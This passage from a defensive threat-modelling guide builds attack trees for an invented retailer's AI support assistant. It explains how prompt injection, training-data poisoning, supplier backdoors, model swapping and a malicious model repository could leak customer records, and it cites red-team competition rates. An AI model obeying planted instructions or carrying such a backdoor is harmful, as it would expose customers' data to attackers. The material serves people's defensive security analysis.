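Once the tree is finished, the team can calculate which combinations of leaves reach the root. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) defines the meaning of a tree as the set of attacks it describes, regardless of how the analyst arranged the branches. The calculation starts at the leaves, each of which is a single-step attack. At an OR node, the team collects all the children's attacks. At an AND node, it joins one attack from each child into a combined attack, and repeats this for every possible choice.

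Suppose a burglar has to get past a lock and then open the door. They can steal the key, force the lock or pick it, so the OR node for the lock has three attacks. Joining each one to "open the door" gives three ways into the building.

For the attacker's own session at the retailer, the OR node gives {a1, B}, {P} and {R}. Joining C to each produces three attacks. For a victim's session, the corresponding node gives {a2, B}, {P} and {R}, and the attacker has two ways to get the records out, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 attacks. The remaining branches add one each, for a total of eleven:

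| Attack set | What happens |
|---|---|
| {a1, B, C} | The attacker tells the model to look up other customers and reads the answers in the chat |
| {P, C} | The attacker types the backdoor's trigger, and the model looks up other customers |
| {R, C} | The replaced model looks up other customers for the attacker |
| {a2, B, d1} | A forum post makes the model email the victim's records to the attacker |
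| {a2, B, d2} | A forum post makes the model put the victim's records into an image address |
| {P, d1} | The victim's question sets off the backdoor, and the model emails the records |
| {P, d2} | The victim's question sets off the backdoor, and the records leave in an image address |
| {R, d1} | The replaced model emails the victim's records |
| {R, d2} | The replaced model puts the victim's records into an image address |
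| {E, F} | The attacker's questions draw out details from old tickets |
| {X} | Loading the file starts a program that copies customer records |

All eleven are minimal attack sets, meaning that each reaches the root but would fail to if any of its leaves were removed. The set {a1, B, C, d1} also reaches the root, but it is not minimal because the attacker doesn't need the email. *How hard can it be?* (2024) explains that adding a step to a successful attack in such a tree never makes it fail, so the minimal attacks are enough to describe every successful one. This holds only for trees without countermeasures or a required order of steps. The sets don't record the order of steps, so the team needs to keep the tree as well as the table.

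"How hard can it be?" also recommends examining minimal attacks with few steps, because they represent the main threats. Its tree of how intruders first got in during the Wocao hacking campaign has three minimal attacks. Two consist of a single software vulnerability, and the third combines two steps. This is a sensible first check, but the number of steps depends partly on how finely the analyst divided them. {X} has only one leaf because the team put the malicious file, the loading and the server's access into one sentence. It may still be harder for an attacker than {a1, B, C}, which takes little more than a chat message in the current design.

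A minimal set can also understate the damage. {a2, B, d1} gives the attacker one victim's records, which is enough to reach the root. The set omits C because the attack succeeds without it, but if C also holds, the same forum post could make the model look up thousands of other customers and email all their records. The retailer should care about this difference, and the team can account for it by drawing a second tree with the root "the records of many customers reach the attacker".

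### Different drawings and repeated steps

Two people may draw the same attacks quite differently. A colleague might prefer to treat the altered models separately instead of dividing most of the tree by session:

`OR(AND(SAND(a1, B), C), AND(SAND(a2, B), OR(d1, d2)), AND(OR(P, R), OR(C, d1, d2)), AND(E, F), X)`

This gives the same eleven sets, although it looks like a different analysis. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that two trees describe the same attacks exactly when two simple rules can transform one into the other. One rule removes an unnecessary intermediate node, and the other replaces a step that has alternatives with separate attacks. The rules apply to trees with OR and AND nodes, so they would not capture a difference in the order of steps. A team that disagrees about the layout can compare the sets first and, if they match, choose whichever drawing its readers find easier.

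P and R each appear twice in the session-based drawing, and a repeated leaf could mean one event or two. Mauw and Oostdijk let several branches share a node. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) uses plain trees without shared nodes because sharing allows several interpretations. The label "Window" appears twice in its drawing of a data centre, and the reader cannot tell from the tree alone whether both refer to the same window.

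How many times an action should appear in the tree can depend on what the team wants to know. Kordy and colleagues imagine an attacker who must open three doors with the same key. Including "open door" once is enough to find out whether the attack is possible, but the analyst has to count all three doors to find out how long it takes.

P at the retailer is a single event, since one poisoned model serves every session. B is less clearly a single event, because the model may obey customers' messages and retrieved posts at different rates, even though the same weakness makes it obey both. One letter for B is enough to work out the sets, but the team may need two success rates for it when scoring them.

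### Adding countermeasures

An attack-defence tree shows countermeasures next to the steps they hinder. In the version by Kordy and colleagues, an attack node can have a defence as a child, that defence can have an attack on it as a child, and so on for as long as is useful. A defence can also break down into parts, with its own OR and AND nodes.

The attack tree for the data-centre example includes a short history of passwords. Attackers guessed passwords by trying dictionary words, so companies required strong passwords with digits and symbols. People then wrote the strong passwords on sticky notes or reused them for other accounts, which gave attackers two new ways in. In the same tree, a security guard protects the building, but an attacker could bribe him, steal his keys, or overpower him with greater numbers and weapons. Video cameras with remote surveillance are the defence against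 all three.

The retailer's team could begin at d1. One defence is to let the email tool write only to the address on the logged-in customer's account. An attacker could get around that defence by getting the address changed before the email goes out, perhaps by deceiving the support staff. The team might respond by sending a confirmation message to the old address. It can stop there if it can test the confirmation, by the same rule as for leaves.

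This kind of tree is particularly useful for exposing a weak defence. Somebody might protect C with the system prompt's existing instruction to look up only the current customer's record. An attacker could defeat this by making the model disregard the instruction, which is B in direct prompt injection, and an altered model could disregard it too. The instruction may lower the attacker's chances, but it adds no separate obstacle. If the server enforces the restriction instead, the attacker can't get past it just by making the model obey them.

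Kordy and colleagues draw defences as children of attacks, but whether a defence cancels an attack depends on the interpretation the analyst chooses. Nagaraja and Bahsi explicitly assume that a defence makes a step more difficult but does not remove it from the tree. This is the safer assumption for a filter that looks for malicious text, because some wordings will get past it. The team can treat a permission that the retailer has withdrawn as a stronger defence, as long as it has checked that no other program restores the permission. The team should therefore label each defence as either a reduction or an enforced control.

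### Common faults

The root should name a harm, and the most tempting mistake is to write "prompt injection", which is a technique. In the retailer's tree, only three of the eleven attack sets contain B, the leaf that both kinds of prompt injection need, so a tree with prompt injection at the root would miss the other eight. The team building it might also work only on making the model refuse instructions, when the purpose is to keep customers' records private.

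Another common result is a flat list of techniques, often after a team has copied a catalogue's entries under one heading. If all eleven leaves of the retailer's tree stood directly under the root with OR links, each would appear to be a complete attack, although only X reaches the root alone. Someone would then report that the chat page leaks records because it loads images from any address. Loading an image leaks nothing by itself, since the model must first put a record into the address. Without AND links, the tree also doesn't show that the retailer can stop an attack by removing any one of its necessary steps.

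Teams that concentrate on the model tend to leave out conventional attacks. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* points out that these may come before an attack on the model in most campaigns, for example when an intruder steals a model file through a flaw in a network service. It also describes a considerable gap between machine learning experts and security experts. At the retailer, R is more likely to begin with an engineer's stolen password than with expertise in neural networks. Nagaraja and Bahsi account for conventional attacks by putting stolen credentials and intercepted connections in the same trees as prompt injection and poisoned training data.

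The retailer's tree has a gap of this kind, because it covers only routes through the assistant and its model files. A thief with a database administrator's password could copy every customer record without using the assistant. The team should connect the web shop's existing threat model to the same root, or at least note on the diagram that the eleven sets exclude such attacks.

The opposite danger is a tree so large that nobody reads it. Nagaraja and Bahsi list several forms of direct injection, including instructions written by a person, commands in the parameters of a web request, and text disguised by encoding or invisible characters. These are worth listing as test cases, but giving each its own leaf multiplies the number of attack sets. If the retailer split a2 into ten leaves, one for each way of disguising a post, the branch for a victim's session would have 12 × 2 = 24 attack sets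 instead of 6, and the whole tree would have 29. The 18 extra sets would hardly change what the retailer should do.

Van hamme and colleagues limit the growth of attack trees by building them only for the most consequential harms and including only routes that exist in the system. For instance, a tree about corrupted records would not include ways to get data out. A team can also adapt someone else's tree. Shostack recommends going through it node by node and considering whether each problem, or a variant of it, affects the system in the diagram. He warns that trees for general use are hard to create even for security experts, so a borrowed tree may be incomplete.

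Pruning cannot make a tree complete, but Van hamme and colleagues argue that a well-ordered tree is easy to correct. If researchers discovered another way for a chat page to send data to an outside server, the retailer's team would add a leaf beside d1 and d2. The calculation would then give three new attack sets, because the attacker could combine that method with {a2, B}, {P} or {R}.

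## Poisoning and model tampering branches

Three leaves of the retailer's attack tree, P, R and X, concern the model itself. Each is one letter in the tree but takes several steps in practice. For the invented retailer, the team might expand them like this:

- P: the model has a backdoor from poisoned tickets (sequential AND)
  - The attacker gets tickets that pair a trigger with a wanted reply into the archive
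  - The fine-tuning job selects enough of those tickets
  - The model learns the connection
  - The new model passes its tests and goes live
- R: someone has altered or replaced the model (OR)
  - The supplier's model arrives with a backdoor that survives the retailer's fine-tuning
  - Someone swaps the model in the registry (sequential AND)
    - The attacker gains the right to save models there
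    - The attacker saves an altered model or adapter as the current version
    - The live server loads it
  - Someone alters the parameters on the live server
- X: code in a model file runs with database and network access (sequential AND)
  - A file with the attacker's code reaches the retailer
  - A person or program runs the code
  - The code can reach customer records and the internet

R originally meant only a replaced file. It can also stand for a backdoor from the supplier, because both combine with the other leaves in the same way. The tree therefore still has eleven attack sets.

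The branches differ in the access an attacker needs and in what the retailer could notice. In the table below, a hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents.

| Branch | Access the attacker needs | Signs the retailer could see |
|---|---|---|
| P | Writing tickets and influencing the replies in them | Many tickets with the same odd phrase or nearly the same reply |
| R, through the supplier | A way into the supplier's training data or release process | Often none until the trigger appears, then tool requests that don't fit the question |
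| R, in the registry | An account that can save models | A version with no matching training job, or a hash that differs from the approved one |
| R, on the live server | Administrator's rights, or for some hardware attacks a program on the same machine | Changed answers although the stored file is intact |
| X | A way to get somebody to open a file | New programs or connections to unknown addresses soon afterwards |

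### How planted examples create a backdoor

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to make the text in its training examples more probable. If some examples contain a trigger that is always followed by the response an attacker wants, the model fits those examples better by connecting the two. The other examples don't contain the trigger, so they do little to undo the connection, and the model still answers ordinary questions normally.

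The trigger can look ordinary. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), it is an emotional writing style, planted by a company that supplies a small part of the fine-tuning data, so a filter that flags strange strings would miss it. The response can look innocent too. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes poisoned examples in which the model's reply is just a word of agreement such as "Sure", yet after fine-tuning the trigger leads the model to continue with harmful text. A filter that flags dangerous answers would miss these examples.

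### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoning during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data. Under that assumption, large models would be hard to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data.

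The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. As Anthropic explains, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The attack was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. They compared the models' output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. In Anthropic's charts, the final increase is about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for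 the others.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the retailer's situation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved similarly.

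These results cast doubt on one of the controls in OWASP's AI Exchange, a guide to AI security. The guide suggests adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are few of them. In these experiments, a hundred times more clean data was not enough to counteract the poisoned examples.

The result is limited because writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, 13 billion parameters is small for a current model, and the researchers didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training set, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of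 one web page could simply make that page longer.

### From gibberish to a harmful command

A follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also tested a harmful action and included the later training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without altering the model again.

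One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to get into the agent's input. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at that company. After all the clean training, the largest model ran the command on 92.7% of prompts with the file path but only 10.5% with the rare string. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so these figures are higher than the success rate of a single attempt. For the file path, the rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%.

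The wording of the poison mattered a great deal. Some documents demonstrated the behaviour in a conversation between a user and an assistant, while others stated the rule in prose, such as a note about a software change. With the file path, the demonstrations achieved 3.2% on the largest model and the prose 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a habit that later training overwrites, whereas the prose teaches something more like a fact. Either way, a defender who searches the data only for suspicious chat transcripts would miss the stronger attack.

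These results make it more plausible that poisoning can cause serious harm, but they don't show that 250 documents are enough to produce harmful actions. The main runs used far more poison, around half a million documents by the paper's ratio. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, compared with 13 billion for the largest in the 2025 experiment. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but nobody has shown this.

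### Getting poison into the tickets

The retailer's dishonest customer can put a trigger in a question but can't choose the reply that follows it, because staff write the replies. Fine-tuning a support assistant normally teaches it to produce those replies. These experiments leave out that obstacle. Souly and colleagues controlled both the trigger and what followed it, as would the data supplier in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*.

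At the retailer, the customer could get around this by using direct prompt injection to make the assistant write the reply they want, then asking for a human. When staff take over the conversation, it becomes a ticket, and the assistant's bad reply goes into the archive with the rest of it. A support worker with a grievance could type the reply directly.

The most useful control is therefore to train only on replies that staff wrote or approved. To do this, the retailer needs a provenance record for each ticket that names the customer's account, the author of each reply and any later editor. The record also lets the team limit how many tickets one account can contribute, which is worth doing if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. The team should also store a hash of each ticket, although this only reveals later changes and won't detect a ticket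 that was already poisoned when it arrived.

OWASP also suggests splitting the training data at random, training a separate model on each part and ignoring any model whose answers differ from the others'. Souly and colleagues' results give some reason to think this might help. If 250 poisoned examples are enough and 100 are not, splitting the 250 among three models gives each about 83. However, those thresholds come from pretraining on gibberish, and an attacker could plant three times as many examples. The retailer would also have to run three models for every answer.

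### Models with a backdoor from the supplier

An attacker who publishes a model controls all of its training data. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attacker who fine-tunes an open model for a particular profession, adds a backdoor and publishes it on a public repository such as Hugging Face. The trigger is a combination of one to five words that the model's users would naturally write together, such as the names of two streaming programs. When the trigger appears, the model looks up the user's stored details and hides them in what looks like an ordinary search request to a documentation site run by the attacker. It also answers the user's question helpfully, so the user has little reason to be suspicious.

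The retailer's assistant has no web search, but a backdoor could use its lookup and email tools in the same way. A poisoner who knew nothing about the retailer's tools would find this harder, but one preparing a model for online shops in general could make a reasonable guess at them.

The retailer's own fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor from the supplier's model. OWASP lists retraining on clean data as a control, and Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the file-path backdoor stayed at about 92% through all three stages of clean training. It was barely visible before the first stage because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent gives commands. A team that tests only the downloaded model could therefore find nothing, then bring out the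 backdoor with its own fine-tuning.

### Swapping or altering a model in use

The registry is a shorter route, since an attacker with an engineer's password needs no knowledge of training. They can save a model they prepared elsewhere as the current version, or add an adapter. Adding an adapter doesn't change the large main file, so a check on that file alone would pass.

For insiders and operators, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends separation of duties, approval workflows and audit logs. At the retailer, this could mean that only the fine-tuning job can save a model and a second person must approve it before the live server will load it. The engineer's password alone would then not be enough to get a model onto the live server. The team should also check that nobody can change the approval rule with the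 same password.

Attackers can alter a model's parameters without changing any file. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) describes Rowhammer, an attack that reads neighbouring rows of memory so often that bits in the parameters flip. The copy on disk remains intact, so checking its hash won't detect the change. This attack is unlikely against a router shop, so it makes sense to note it without analysing it further. An intruder with administrator rights on the live server is much more likely.

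### Code that comes with a model

A model file's format largely determines whether loading it can run an attacker's code. A file in Python's pickle format can contain commands that run as a program reads it. Formats such as safetensors store only the parameters and a description of them, so loading the file should not run any code from it unless the loading program has a flaw. The retailer can refuse all other formats and first open each new file on an isolated machine.

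That rule would not have been enough in May 2026, when a malicious Hugging Face repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release. The security company HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the repository copied the genuine description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script printed fake training output, then called a function that was named as if it verified a checksum but actually fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. After several further downloads, a program was collecting saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

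The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that looked automatically generated. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer's report. The case was not isolated. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) describes hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and on ClawHub, which distributes add-ons for agents.

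The attack didn't depend on the format of the model's parameters, because the malicious code was in a separate script that users ran themselves. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same script, and five had names that included GGUF, another parameter format. A safe format protects only against code inside the parameter file, so the retailer also needs a rule about scripts. For example, it could take only the parameter and configuration files from a repository and load them with its own software.

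The malware worked only on Windows and failed silently on Linux and macOS. It would not have affected the retailer's live server if that server ran Linux, but it could have stolen the registry password from an engineer who tried the model on a Windows laptop. The attacker could then have gone on to R. X therefore needs to cover every machine where somebody opens a model, and the isolated machine shouldn't hold any valuable passwords.

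### What a signature shows

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the key holder signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. If the live server refuses any model that the fine-tuning job hasn't signed, an attacker who can write to the registry still can't get an altered model into use without the secret key.

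OWASP points out that a model consists of many files, and the signature has to cover every file the model needs to run, including the configuration, the code that runs it and the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Otherwise an attacker can change one of these files without touching the parameters. The server also has to check which version it is loading, because an old model with a known weakness still has a valid signature.

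The signature doesn't show what the model learned. If poisoned tickets enter the next fine-tuning round, the job will train on them and sign the result, and every check will pass. A supplier that unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages will sign its model in good faith. The publisher of the fake Privacy Filter could also have added a valid signature to its files. Only users who knew that the files should be signed with OpenAI's key could have spotted the fake from that signature.

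Provenance records for the training data fill part of this gap. They show which sources went into a model, so if a source is later found to be bad, the team can find other models that used it. But a complete and accurate record doesn't show whether a source is poisoned, so somebody still has to judge whether each source deserves trust.

### Why a failed search proves little

Behavioural tests are good at finding damage that appears in ordinary use, such as wrong warranty advice, but poor at finding backdoors, which stay hidden unless a test happens to contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general tests (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size) and never produced the malicious command on a standard set of ordinary requests.

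Trying many triggers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 5,000 that customers commonly use. There are about 21 billion possible combinations, and the team doesn't know that the number of words is three. Even the right trigger may not be enough. A tester who knew the exact rare-string trigger and tried it 32 times with one of Hu and colleagues' prompts would still have seen nothing about nine times out of ten.

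OWASP explains that inspecting the model is no easier, because people can't interpret its parameters. Automated detectors may do better, but a team should check what kind of backdoor their developers tested them on. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) used 2,000 training examples, of which 1,600 were backdoor samples, with triggers such as "show my login credentials". Such a backdoor is probably much easier to find than one planted with a few hundred examples among many thousands and triggered by a popular router's name.

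If a test finds a backdoor, the team can withdraw the model. If it finds nothing, P and R should stay in the tree, and the threat model should list the triggers and tasks the team tried. The team should still run the tests on every new version, especially if they record the model's tool requests as well as its text. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to restrict and monitor an agent's actions than to guarantee clean data, because a backdoor eventually has to produce an action. For the retailer, limits on the lookup tool, the email addresses and the chat page's images would also apply to a poisoned model. They would not stop X, whose code can reach the database without going through the model.

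## Prompt injection branches

An attacker needs only a customer login or a free forum account for prompt injection, whereas poisoning or tampering with a model requires access to its training data or files. Three leaves of the retailer's attack tree cover prompt injection. In a1 the attacker types instructions into their own chat, in a2 a planted forum post enters another customer's session, and in B the model follows the injected instructions. These leaves are easier to test if the team splits the attack into smaller conditions.

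### Five conditions for a harmful injection

An injection does harm only if the attacker's text is somewhere the system reads, the system adds it to the model's context, the model follows it, the model has authority that is useful to the attacker, and the model's output has an effect. These five conditions sit under an AND node. The authority is a standing permission, while the other four conditions have to occur in the order listed.

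| Condition | Attacker's own session | Victim's session | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is in place | The attacker types it (a1) | The attacker posts it on the forum (start of a2) | Post a harmless marked sentence and see whether it reaches the retrieval store |
| The system adds it to the context | Always | If the post matches the question (end of a2) | Ask common questions and log which passages the search returns |
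| The model obeys | B | B | Try harmless test instructions many times |
| The model has useful authority | If it can read other customers' records (C) | Always, because it can read the victim's | Read the tools' permissions |
| The output has an effect | Always, because the attacker reads the chat | If email can go anywhere (d1) or the page loads any image (d2) | Read the rules of the email tool and the chat page |

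Some conditions have alternatives (OR links), such as the victim's two ways out in the last row. The team can check most of the conditions in the table by reading code and logs, but it can only estimate how often the model follows injected instructions.

Brodt and colleagues cite a shorter list of conditions, the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". An application can leak data if it is exposed to untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and can communicate externally. The list does not include whether the model follows injected instructions, in effect assuming that some text will eventually make it do so. This is a prudent assumption for a quick check of a design.

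Getting a post into a victim's context is probably easier than it looks. The scammer can write the post using the wording of a common question about a popular router. They can then open a customer account, ask that question and see whether the answer draws on the post.

The harmful action may also come later than the planted text. Brodt and colleagues describe instructions that take effect only after an ordinary event, such as the user saying thanks. A tester who checks only the model's next answer would miss them.

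### Routes into the context

*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises how much authority AI companies want each source of text in the context to have. A user's message should have medium authority, and web pages, retrieved documents, tool results, other agents' messages and automatically saved memories should have none, but nothing inside the model enforces these levels.

| Route | Who can put text there | At the retailer |
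|---|---|---|
| User message | Anyone who can chat | Open to every customer |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Closed, because the assistant sends email but doesn't read it |
| Web page | The site's owner and often its commenters | Closed, because the assistant doesn't browse |
| Retrieved document | Staff and forum members | Open through forum posts |
| Image | Whoever supplies the picture | Closed unless customers can upload photos |
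| Tool description | Whoever supplies the tool | Open only to insiders, because the retailer wrote the descriptions |
| Tool result | Whoever entered the data that the tool returns | Open if records include text such as delivery notes |
| Another agent's message | Anyone who can influence that agent | Closed, because there is only one agent |
| Long-term memory | Anyone whose text the system saves | Closed, because the assistant has no memory |

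The team should keep the closed routes in its notes, with the change that would open each one. For instance, if users could send in photos of a broken router, an attacker could put written instructions in a picture, and a filter that checks only typed text would miss them. Attackers can also hide text from people by using invisible characters or matching the text colour to the background, as Brodt and colleagues describe, so a forum moderator could approve a post without seeing everything the model will read.

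A delivery note is fairly harmless while only its author's session loads it. It becomes more dangerous if staff start using the assistant to process orders, because a customer's note would then enter a session with an employee's permissions. Brodt and colleagues list a similar case from July 2025, in which a form for prospective customers carried instructions to Agentforce, Salesforce's agent. The attack could get customer data out through an expired web domain that cost $5 to buy and was still on the list of permitted addresses. Such lists therefore need regular checking.

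Tool descriptions are a less obvious route. The model reads them to decide which tool to use, so an instruction in a description can affect a conversation even if the model never uses that tool. This matters most when the tool comes from another company, for example through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Brodt and colleagues list a case from April 2025 in which a malicious MCP server obtained users' conversations with an agent. If the retailer adds an outside tool, it should review the description, save the approved text and refuse later changes until someone has read them. It should also treat the tool's results as untrusted, because a tool with a harmless description can still return malicious data.

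A message from another agent is only as trustworthy as the text that agent has read. Suppose the retailer adds an agent that approves refunds, and the assistant sends it a summary of each conversation. An instruction in a forum post could end up in the summary, and the refund agent might trust the instruction because the summary came from inside the company.

### Planted documents and memory entries

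A planted document affects only the sessions that retrieve it. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence, and contrast it with an entry in long-term memory, which the software loads into every conversation. At the retailer, a planted post about one router would have no effect when a customer asked about a printer, but a planted memory entry would be in the context whatever the customer asked.

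Planting a memory takes an extra step because the attacker first has to get the model, or the program that selects memories, to save the text. The model then has to obey it in a later session. Both steps succeeded in a 2024 attack listed by Brodt and colleagues, in which a web page planted an entry in ChatGPT's memory that kept leaking data. Deleting the original page or post doesn't remove such an entry.

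A bad memory entry is a more reliable attack than a shared document, but it harms only one customer if each customer has a separate memory. One forum post can enter the session of everyone who asks a matching question. If the retailer adds memory, the team should therefore give it a separate leaf beside a2, with its own controls. These could include saving only what the customer typed and letting the customer see and delete entries.

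Retrieval poisoning can work without instructions. A forum post might give a scammer's phone number as the retailer's helpline. A model that repeats the number is summarising its sources as intended, so this attack doesn't need B. The attack belongs in a separate tree with the root "customers follow fraudulent advice". The defence is to check whether a source is allowed to supply contact details.

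*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 papers on attacks and defences and finds that most treat retrieved content and training data as trusted. That assumption may be reasonable for a collection of staff handbooks, but a defence tested under it could fail on the retailer's forum posts.

### Injection without a jailbreak

Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a bomb. Prompt injection means getting it to follow an attacker's text instead of the application's or user's instructions. One message can do both, but Damianakis and Psounis give examples of each without the other. Making a support bot recommend a competitor is only prompt injection, because it breaks only the application's rules. Asking a model with no system prompt for forbidden content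 is only jailbreaking, because there are no application rules to override.

Brodt and colleagues treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as successive stages, in which the injection gets instructions into the context and the jailbreak overcomes the model's refusal. They also count breaking the system prompt's restrictions as jailbreaking, whereas Damianakis and Psounis would call it injection. The retailer doesn't need to settle this disagreement, but for each attack the team should ask whether the model would have any reason to refuse. The assistant normally looks up orders and emails the details, so a planted instruction to do the same with a different address may need no jailbreak. Brodt and colleagues make the same point about any action the model would ordinarily perform.

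The choice of attack goal therefore affects the test results. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares fixed attack goals with goals close to the user's request. On AgentDojo, a public set of tests for agents, the fixed goals succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.8% of first attempts, while nearby goals that led to an incorrect result succeeded in 13.7%. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were 0.7% and 3.4%. When the nearby goal was harmful, the rates were 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.4% for Claude Opus 5, so the models seem better at resisting harmful goals than goals that lead to plausible mistakes. The retailer should test with small changes, such as a different order number or email address, as well as with obviously malicious commands.

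A good score on a jailbreak test is weak evidence about B. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorted attacks into 24 combinations of target and technique, and found that three prominent sets of tests covered at most six combinations, with no overlap. HarmBench tests only whether attacks can bypass safety training, while AgentDojo and InjecAgent test injections through outside data. A supplier that quotes only a HarmBench score hasn't shown how its model handles an injection in a forum post.

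### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that use tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

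In each scenario, the participant controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, file or web page. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about an important deadline as read. To test whether an attack had succeeded, most scenarios used a program to check whether the agent had performed the harmful action and a model to judge whether the final answer concealed it. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the model.

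The participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3.2% of the total. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that use tools were the most vulnerable overall, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition.

These rates exclude attacks that the model's answer revealed. Those attacks would still matter to the retailer, because an honest answer does little for a customer whose address has already gone to a stranger. When they are included, Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate.

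In other respects the competition made the attack easier than it would be in practice, because participants saw the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. Participants also divided their effort unevenly, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Some of the companies whose models were tested helped design the scenarios, although participants saw the models under random names.

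The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model, while none that had worked on the openly available Qwen3 VL succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare an attack without access to the retailer's model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, writes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such comparisons can help a company choose a model, since robustness differed sharply between models and didn't consistently follow capability.

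*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition that also included direct injection. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded, and indirect injection had a higher success rate than direct injection. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* includes a case in which an attacker got an agent to retrieve another patient's medical record, which is similar to {a1, B, C} at the retailer.

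### Attacks found on real websites

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared seven newer models on 1,024 browsing tasks, using injections from live web pages. They first tried each injection unchanged. If it failed, other models revised it using the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table gives rounded success rates.

| Model | Original text | After revision | Revised, to change the answer | Revised, to change data or settings |
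|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 94% | 98% | 82% |
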